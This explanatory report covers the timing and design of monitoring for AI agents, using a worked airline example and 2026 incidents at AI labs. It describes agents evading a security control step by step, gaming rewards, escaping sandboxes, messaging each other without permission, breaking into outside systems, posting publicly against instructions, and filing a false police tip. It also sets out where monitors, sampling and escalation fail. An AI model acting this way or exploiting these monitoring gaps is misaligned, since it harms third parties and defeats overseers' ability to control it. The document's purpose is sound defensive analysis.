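Earlier checks take more work, partly because the monitor rereads the same material. The table is based on an assumed session of 100 actions in ten equal turns, in which the monitor reads the whole session so far at each check.

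| Time of review | Actions read per session | False alarms it can bear | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | 5,050 | Few, because each one holds up work | The action itself |
| After each turn | 550 | Some, if pauses are short | The rest of the task |
| After the session | 100 | As many as reviewers can clear | Damage that staff can still undo, and repeats in later sessions |
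| Later, on a 2% sample | 2 on average | As many as reviewers can clear, with less urgency | Future cases of common faults |

Checking first also slows the agent. At three seconds a check, 100 actions take five minutes longer.

False alarms are usually the bigger obstacle. Suppose the airline's agent takes 20,000 actions a day, two of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 200 flags a day, fewer than two of them correct. If every flag stopped the action until a person reviewed it, about 200 travellers a day would wait unnecessarily. But if only 1,000 of the actions can't be undone, and the airline checks only those beforehand, about ten travellers would wait.

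Even an operator that checks every action first also needs to review the whole record of an agent's work, because checks on single actions can miss harm that builds up over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that got around a security control in a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole record as it grows. This monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it, and the user can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

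### Actions that can't be undone

To decide whether a flag should stop an action, the airline can compare two costs. Let q be the chance that a flagged action is harmful, L the extra loss if a harmful action runs and reviewers find it only later, and D the cost of holding up a harmless one. Holding the action is worthwhile when

q × L > (1 − q) × D

In the example above, q is about 1%. If a needless hold costs $5 in staff time and annoyance, the airline should hold any action with L above about $500. A $2,000 refund to a stranger's account is above this limit. A wrong seat, which staff can correct for $40, is below it, so the agent can change seats without a hold, and a monitor can review the session afterwards. For actions that could injure someone or destroy the booking system, the estimate of q is too uncertain to rely on, so a person should approve each one.

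Publishing something is hard to undo, even if the publisher can delete it. The long-running OpenAI model had instructions to post its results from a training benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. It followed the benchmark's instructions instead and submitted the results to a public GitHub page. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

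An operator can sometimes make an action reversible for long enough to review it. The airline could hold refunds for two hours before sending them to the bank, or keep deleted records for 30 days. Saved copies of a model make its training reversible too. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training of its model Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company resumed from a copy that predated the behaviour, so it did not lose the whole run.

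The period for undoing an action has to be longer than the whole response, which is the sum of four times:

response time = wait for the next check + time the check takes + wait for a person + time to stop or undo the action

If the airline's monitor reads sessions within 30 minutes and staff answer its flags within an hour, a two-hour hold on refunds leaves at least half an hour to cancel a flagged refund. A one-hour hold would often be too short.

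### How three laboratories time their reviews

OpenAI started by reviewing sessions after they ended. In March 2026, its monitor reviewed internal coding agents' work within about 30 minutes of the end of a session. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that over five months the system covered tens of millions of records and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests. No alerts reached the highest severity. The moderate-severity alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one.

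However, the monitor did not cover everything. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI (2026), OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on that test. It later replayed the recorded behaviour through an improved version of the system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape. In the real incident, the breach at Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after that point, so review with a half-hour delay might have been fast enough to prevent it. The replay is weak evidence about future attacks because OpenAI had improved the system after learning what happened.

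OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the newer system, which has four automated layers and a human response. As NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains, the layers run from cheap to expensive:

- Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals, screen the traffic.
- A reviewing model reads what the probes flag, plus a random 5% of what they don't.
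- An investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases and can run code to examine the evidence.
- For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the agent's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

The random 5% also gives a rough estimate of how many real cases the probes miss. If it contained three, the probes would probably have passed about 60 in all.

OpenAI does not use the probes for reinforcement learning of the most capable models or for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewing model checks this work after each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes, which matters because a single turn can last for hours.

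Where OpenAI has turned on paging, urgent alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically. In September, a model in training reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most capable models while it strengthened their containment.

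That case occurred in the one kind of work for which OpenAI pages people at any hour. Diario TI reports that there are too many false alarms to do this for all work. For other traffic, OpenAI pages people only during working hours, and for internal Codex traffic it doesn't page them at all. If working hours are 9:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, an alert just after closing on Friday could wait 63 hours for a person. Reducing false alarms would therefore shorten the worst delays more than a faster monitor would.

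OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop a job. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before producing more output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the 35 seconds to the temporarily stored results of earlier permission checks, which OpenAI uses to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. But stopping the model's output doesn't reverse what the agent has done, and a program the agent started may keep running.

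Anthropic relied more on review after the fact. Its risk report of August 2026, with data up to 15 July, describes automated monitors that read records of internal use. According to Diario TI, Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some traffic, including the cybersecurity tests in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. At that rate, a fault would have to occur in about 350 sessions for the sample to have an even chance of including one of them, and in about 1,500 for a 95% chance.

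On 31 August Anthropic announced a classifier that checks a model's actions in the company's own test environments before the model takes them. If a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Early checks suit these environments because a false alarm interrupts one test run, while a missed escape could harm outsiders.

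In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the August report and found that human review still ran days behind. METR judged the risk to be low, mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of the safeguards.

Google DeepMind first used a prototype to review about a million coding tasks after the fact, then based a live monitor for its agent Gemini Spark on that prototype. DeepMind says most flagged events occurred because the agent misunderstood something or was overzealous. These events may still need correcting, but if a system paged reviewers at night for each one, they would soon start ignoring it.

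During training, a check that lowers a model's reward can teach the model to hide the behaviour the check looks for. When a monitor at OpenAI flags a training sample, the company keeps the sample and leaves the reward unchanged. The monitor runs separately, so it doesn't delay training. Anthropic also modified its classifier for training environments to avoid rewarding evasion. An operator that trains its own agent should therefore keep the monitor's flags out of the reward, even when it uses them to stop a dangerous run.

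### When the risk score arrives after the merge

In a hazard analysis published in June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues combined three methods to trace how such delays affect a laboratory whose agents write code. Analysts use STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) to search an organisation's published plans for duties that nobody has been assigned. They use STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) to list the orders that people and systems can give and identify how each could cause harm, for example by coming too late. They use FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to examine how ordinary variations in several jobs could combine into a failure even though no part has broken.

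In their model of the laboratory, four things should inform the decision to merge a change into the company's software: the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review requirements, and the monitor's risk score. The monitor starts only after the session ends. If the session ends at 10:00, a colleague approves the change at 10:15 and the score arrives at 10:30, the colleague has decided without the score, even though the monitor may have worked exactly as designed.

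The simplest remedy is to merge only after the score arrives. In this example that adds 15 minutes, which a developer can spend on other work. When that delay is too long, the company can merge low-risk changes immediately but keep them out of the live product until the score arrives. Anthropic already runs an automated review of changes to its infrastructure code before they merge.

The agent's explanation can weaken human review even without delays. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads it first tends to confirm the agent's stated intent instead of judging the code independently. Automated monitors may have the same weakness. Diario TI reports that METR found that, in one incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when given the model's reasoning and about 50% without it. One incident can't show how common this is, but operators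 can run the monitor on their own records with and without the agent's reasoning and look into cases where the results differ.

When the company replaces the model, the monitor is still tuned to the old one. Carlucci and colleagues say that if the agent's abilities exceed what the safeguards can handle, the company has to notice and then either improve the safeguards or restrict the agent to work they can cover.

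Other changes happen gradually, as staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the volume of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they can weaken every check, because the checks all depend on the same policies. A rule against a rare disaster may go years without a true alarm, so the lack of alarms is a poor reason to delete it. Reviewers also gradually come to judge the agent's next change against code and tests that the agent itself wrote.

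The analysis can't show how often any of this happens, because it relies on public documents, while FRAM normally relies on watching people work. Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to suggest some of the failure patterns, and they say other analysts might have produced a different list. A company can check whether its own risk scores come too late by comparing when each score arrives with when the change is merged.

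### When flags arrive faster than people clear them

Suppose one reviewer at the airline can clear 100 flags each working day, and the monitor raises 120. The backlog grows by 20 flags a day. After 50 working days it contains 1,000 flags, and a new flag waits ten working days for review. The wait keeps growing as long as the two rates stay the same.

Delays become long even before the reviewer reaches her limit, because flags arrive in bursts and some take longer than others. If λ is the average number of flags per hour and μ the number the reviewer can clear per hour, a standard queueing formula gives

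average time from flag to decision = 1 / (μ − λ)

The formula assumes random arrivals, review times that vary widely, and a λ below μ. Here μ is 12.5 flags an hour.

| Flags per eight-hour day | Share of capacity used | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 90 | 90% | 48 minutes |
| 95 | 95% | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 99 | 99% | 8 hours |
| 100 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

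A team that is always busy will therefore respond slowly, even if it looks efficient. To respond within half an hour on average, the airline should plan for its reviewer to have no flags to clear about a fifth of the time.

Adding staff can clear a backlog, but it takes time. With a second reviewer, the airline could clear 200 flags a day while 120 arrive, so the 1,000 old ones would take another 12 or 13 working days. Reviewing urgent flags first helps sooner. If ten of the 120 are urgent, they wait only minutes, even with one reviewer. But that reviewer can then clear only 90 of the other 110 each day, so their backlog still grows by 20 a day.

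The airline then has to raise fewer flags or accept that people won't read them all. A stricter threshold reduces the number of flags but misses more real faults. For minor flags, reviewing a random 80% and recording the rest as unreviewed is better than letting all of them wait for weeks. Choosing at random keeps the estimated share of true flags unbiased. Reviewers can search the stored records for the unreviewed flags later.

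By spring 2026, Anthropic was building training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, faster than it could vet them. Flagged problems were also accumulating faster than people could filter or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repairs. Stopping new work causes delays, but it shrinks a backlog without lowering the standard of review.

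Clearing flags quickly doesn't help if the decisions are wrong. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissal. An operator can check for wrongly dismissed flags by having a different person re-examine a random sample of dismissals each week.

### Steps for a model release

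The airline should test the monitor on the new agent before that agent does any real work. It can instruct the old and new agents to attempt 100 harmful tasks each in a sealed copy of the booking system with fake payments. If the monitor catches 90 of the old agent's attempts but only 75 of the new one's, the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The airline should then retune the monitor, or not let the new agent pay refunds until the monitor does as well as before. This test measures what OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls "monitorability", which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

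Past incidents are good tests of new safeguards. Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But those incidents had also guided the design of the safeguards, so the test was easier than a new kind of failure would be. The airline should reserve some incidents for testing and keep them from the people who tune the monitor.

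If the airline upgrades the monitor as well, it should retune the monitor's instructions. OpenAI found that monitors built on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. This was partly because OpenAI had written the instructions to suit Sol.

The airline also needs to measure false alarms on harmless work, since they affect whether reviewers can keep up. Suppose the agent handles 5,000 sessions a day, and the monitor flags 1% of the old version's sessions but 3% of the new one's. With a tenth of the traffic on the new version, there are 60 flags a day, and one reviewer who can clear 100 a day keeps up. With all the traffic on it, there are 150, and the backlog grows by 50 a day. Because the reviewer keeps up during the trial, the airline would not see the problem coming unless someone did this calculation before expanding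 it.

Reviewers can sample a new version more heavily at launch without adding staff. Suppose the airline's reviewers normally read 100 random sessions a day, or 2%, in addition to the flagged ones. While the new version has only 500 sessions a day, they can take 80 of the 100 from it. In ten working days they would read 800 of its sessions and have a 98% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects one session in 200. At the usual 2%, they would read 100 and have a 39% chance. Pre-release tests can't replace this sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment.

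Before launch, the airline should set a deadline for each kind of flag and decide what happens if nobody meets it.

| Flag | Deadline for a person | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| A payment or deletion that staff can't undo | Before it runs | The action doesn't run |
| Suspected harm in a session still under way | 30 minutes, at any hour | The session pauses |
| A reversible fault in a finished session | End of the next working day | The agent loses permission for that kind of action |
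| A minor fault in the random sample | One week | The new version gets no more traffic |

Unless software enforces the last column, the deadline is only a target. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI would halt a flagged process unless staff confirmed within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In late October, according to Diario TI, the company was still working on this kind of automatic pause.

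Someone also needs clear authority to restrict the agent. Carlucci and colleagues studied public documents and found a named role that could expand a model's use but none that could restrict it. The airline should name a person for each shift who can withdraw the new version without calling a meeting. That person should practise doing this on test bookings, because stopping an agent after it cancels one ticket and before it issues the next would leave the traveller without a ticket.

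## Searching stored records for failures that were missed

Deadlines for flags don't help with a failure that no monitor flagged. A retrospective review searches stored records for such failures, often with a newer monitor than the one in service when they occurred.

Three cases from 2026 show how long such failures can go unnoticed. In July, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The first break-in was in April. In September, it discovered that another model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In May, agents at OpenAI began exchanging messages without permission, and in July they broke into Hugging Face.

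The delay in each case has four parts. Detection lasts from the act until someone at the company, or one of its monitors, notices something odd. Recognition then lasts until someone understands what happened, escalation until a person with the authority to stop the activity does so, and notification until the company tells those affected.

| Part of the delay | Anthropic's tests | Philadelphia tip | OpenAI's agents |
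|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 84 to 113 days | 72 days | About two weeks |
| Recognition | One day | No separate date | About eight weeks |
| Escalation | Same day as detection | No separate date | Under six hours from the last alert |
| Notification | Three days | Nine days | Same day as recognition |

The parts can overlap, because both companies began stopping tests before they fully understood what had happened.

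The remedy depends on the cause. If grading was slow, the company needs more or faster graders. If nobody looked, it has to monitor more of its traffic. If staff saw a warning and let the work continue, neither will help, and the company has to change who decides whether work continues and what rule they follow.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability by giving them a fictional target to break into. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration gave models internet access in some tests run with an outside partner, Irregular. In three incidents, a model reached real systems and treated them as part of the exercise.

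Anthropic began reviewing its test runs on 23 July, only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. That same day it saw signs that models might have reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found the three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. It sent notice to the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

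The failures were missed because nobody had looked for them. Grading was not slow, since the search produced its results within a day. Anthropic later wrote that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample, for example, would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs.

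US Rep. Casar's office objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair criticism of the systems as Anthropic was using them, but wider use of its monitors could have helped. Anthropic tried one of its offline monitors on the records and concluded that it would have flagged two of the three incidents. In one of those two, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't remarked on it. If this monitor had covered the tests, Anthropic might have learned of the two incidents within days instead of months.

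The monitor would probably have missed the third incident, which involved the model Mythos 5, because it flagged only about 1% of the actions. If the monitor also flags about 1% of harmless actions, as in the airline example, the session would have looked like any other. Running the same monitor sooner would not have corrected the wrong grade.

A correct grade could still have come too late. In that incident, the model published a harmful software package. The registry removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a monitor that waited for the session to end could have started many hours after the damage.

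### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders and claimed to have seen someone matching a description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

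Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic told them it had ended the automated process and added a further check for future tests.

Neither account mentions an earlier warning inside Anthropic, so it seems that nobody was checking the records in this case either. Even if someone had been, the grading standard might have led them to miss the failure. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of this list could have read the record the same night and passed it.

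Detection took 72 of the 81 days. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report AI incidents start when a company knows about them, so such a duty would have covered only the last nine days in this case. Because a company that searches less will have less to report, a reporting rule works better alongside a requirement to search.

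### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

At OpenAI, people and security tools noticed the problem several times before the break-in. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal server | None |
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July incident don't learn how serious this is |
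| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about unusual network activity | Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of the server | Staff open a security incident, rebuild the server and let tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | None at OpenAI until 19 July |
| 19 July | A third alert concerns activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
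| 20 July | Staff connect the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |

Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI learned of the break-in while investigating the 19 July alert, which concerned its own systems.

Part of the fault was that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on these tests. But that doesn't explain why the tests continued after 27 June. By then the on-call staff knew that agents were using the server to exchange messages, and they had two weeks to act before the break-in.

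The response of 5 July went further but dealt mainly with the server. Staff removed the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported one of them to the server's developer. Within a day of the tests resuming, agents had found other ways to reach the internet and leave messages. The fixes had closed particular routes but had not changed what the agents were trying to do. To recognise this as a problem with the agents' behaviour, someone needed both the observations from May and the security findings from July, but different people had them.

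The delay also affected training. The research model behind most of the break-in was trained while agents could use the messages and reach the internet. OpenAI later searched the stored reasoning from one of the training runs that contributed to this model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. A chart of the overall rate would not have shown the rise, so an operator should count failures separately by severity.

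Hindsight bias makes the alert of 27 June look more alarming than it may have looked then, so it is easy to judge the on-call staff too harshly. A fairer review would mix that alert with 50 others from the same month and ask outside security staff, who don't know which alert is under review, which ones justify stopping a test. If they choose it no more often than the others, the alert contained too little information, but if most of them choose it, the decision was at fault.

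OpenAI accepts in hindsight that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

### Listing and keeping the records

Suppose a traveller complains in June that an airline's AI agent paid her refund into a stranger's account in April. The airline wants to know how often this has happened since the agent began work 90 days ago. At 5,000 sessions a day, it has 450,000 sessions to search.

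A search of stored records should start by checking that all the records are included. In its first review, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while it was assembling records for METR. They contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January.

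Even a better monitor would have needed the missing transcripts to find this incident in July. The airline can detect such a gap by comparing the number of sessions in its archive with an independent count, such as the one on its bills for running the model. If the bills show 450,000 sessions and the archive has 438,000, the airline has to find the other 12,000 or report them as missing.

A company also has to keep records long enough. The January incident was discovered at least six months after it happened. A company that deleted transcripts after 90 days would no longer have had the transcript of that incident, and might have lost the April one as well.

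The records should include more than what the agent wrote. Anthropic's monitor had trouble with one incident because it was hard to tell from the transcript alone that the model had harmed anyone. For the airline, the bank's record of which account received the money is much stronger evidence than the agent's statement that it paid the traveller.

### Deciding what to search for

A search needs a target that two people would recognise in the same way. A reviewer can check whether "the agent paid a refund into an account that the traveller had not approved", but "the agent misbehaved" is too vague.

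A clean result also applies only to the kind of failure the search targeted. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from cybersecurity tests, other evaluations, training environments and elsewhere. It announced on 9 September that it had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Nineteen days later it discovered the Philadelphia tip. This did not contradict the earlier result, because a form that ends up as spam is less serious than a break-in. But it showed that the earlier result did not mean that no other model had acted improperly on the internet.

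An operator should therefore write down the target and the severity limit before searching, and log less serious cases instead of discarding them. The airline might search for refunds above $100 that went to the wrong account, but a smaller misdirected refund could reveal the same fault.

### Screening and escalating

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of transcripts closely, so a review starts with a quick screen. Anthropic's screen looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. Claude then read those closely.

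A good screen relies on records that don't depend on the agent's description of its own work. The airline could run a script that compares the account on each booking with the account that received the refund. Suppose 30,000 of the 450,000 sessions included a refund, and the accounts differ in 9,000 of those 30,000, mostly because a relative or an employer paid for the ticket. A judge model reads those 9,000 sessions and passes 300 to people, who confirm 24 wrong payments.

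People should also read a random sample of what each stage discarded. The judge model dismissed 8,700 sessions, and some of these may be real failures. The script passed 441,000, including cases where the booking record was wrong.

Reviewers can rule out more missed failures by sampling only sessions that included a refund. If people read 1,500 of all 441,000 sessions and find no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2% (at 95% confidence), or about 880 missed payments, far more than the 24 found. But only 21,000 of the sessions included a refund. If the 1,500 come from this group, finding no failures limits the number missed to about 42.

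Even a large random sample proves little about very rare failures. Anthropic's screen left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If people read 100,000 of them at random and found no failures, as many as 14,000 transcripts with a failure could remain. The search did find all four known incidents again, which is better evidence, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would do the same about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones, since earlier searches had already found them. For a harder test, the operator can have someone outside the search team plant artificial failures in copies of the records.

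### Explaining what the search finds

A quick search can establish what happened before anyone knows why. On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By 9 September, it had changed its assessment. It thought the reasoning was biased toward that conclusion, and that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said.

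Anthropic reached the new assessment partly by resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in the stored record, sometimes with altered evidence. If a model acts harmfully only because it thinks nothing is real, stronger signs of reality should make it stop. Clearer signs made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Evidence that the target was a real business had no effect on Opus 4.7, but signs that it lacked permission sharply reduced its actions against the target.

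The airline could use the same method to test whether the agent misread an account number or ignored a warning. It should run these tests in a sealed copy of the booking system. Until then, its report should present the dates and payments as findings and the cause as provisional.

### Reporting what was not searched

The report should also state how much the search left out, so that readers can tell a clean result from an incomplete search. The airline might report that it searched 438,000 of 450,000 sessions from a 90-day period, that the other 12,000 are missing, and that it did not examine refunds by staff or contractors. It might add that up to 42 wrong payments may remain among refunds the script passed, and it should give the corresponding figure for sessions the judge model dismissed.

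Reviews should also follow a schedule. Anthropic's review began because another company had disclosed an incident, and the missing transcripts turned up because METR needed records. The July search took about a day, so monthly searches would be practical, and they could have found the April incident within about a month. The airline should search again whenever it gets a better monitor, starting with the sessions in which the agent could have done the most harm.

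### Testing whether today's monitor would have caught it

An operator can also use these records to test a new monitor by replaying an old incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stated that OpenAI's current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. In OpenAI's October replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result.

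OpenAI had expanded its monitoring since July, and the main doubt is how much the replay's result depended on knowledge of the incident. For its search of past training and test records, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. This tuning is sensible for a search, which aims to find more cases of the same kind, but it would make a replay too easy. OpenAI's description does not make clear whether the replayed monitor was tuned this way.

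Replaying the incident through three versions of the monitor would help answer the question. The first is the version in service before the incident, the second is the current version without changes based on the incident, and the third is the current version with those changes. If the first never raised an alert, the second raised one after 20 hours and the third after 30 minutes, most of the third version's speed would come from knowing what to look for, although the second would still have given ten hours' warning.

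The operator also has to replay ordinary work from the same days, because a monitor that flagged every session would also have given an alert within 30 minutes. If the new monitor raises 500 false alarms a day, the operator may not reach the correct alert until after the break-in.

A replay's lead time also depends on which event starts the clock. According to OpenAI's log, agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first confirmed exposure of Hugging Face's internal data. A lead of just over 30 hours suggests that it was measured from a later step, probably on 9 July. Anyone reporting a replay should state which act starts the clock and whether the monitor flagged anything before it.

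A replay also tests only whether an alert would have gone out. The real alerts of 27 June and 5 July came about 14 days and more than five days before the break-in. Both gave much more than 30 hours' warning, yet the tests continued or resumed. To test its newer rule that staff must dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes or pause the work, OpenAI would have to send staff a realistic alert unannounced and time how long they take to stop the run.
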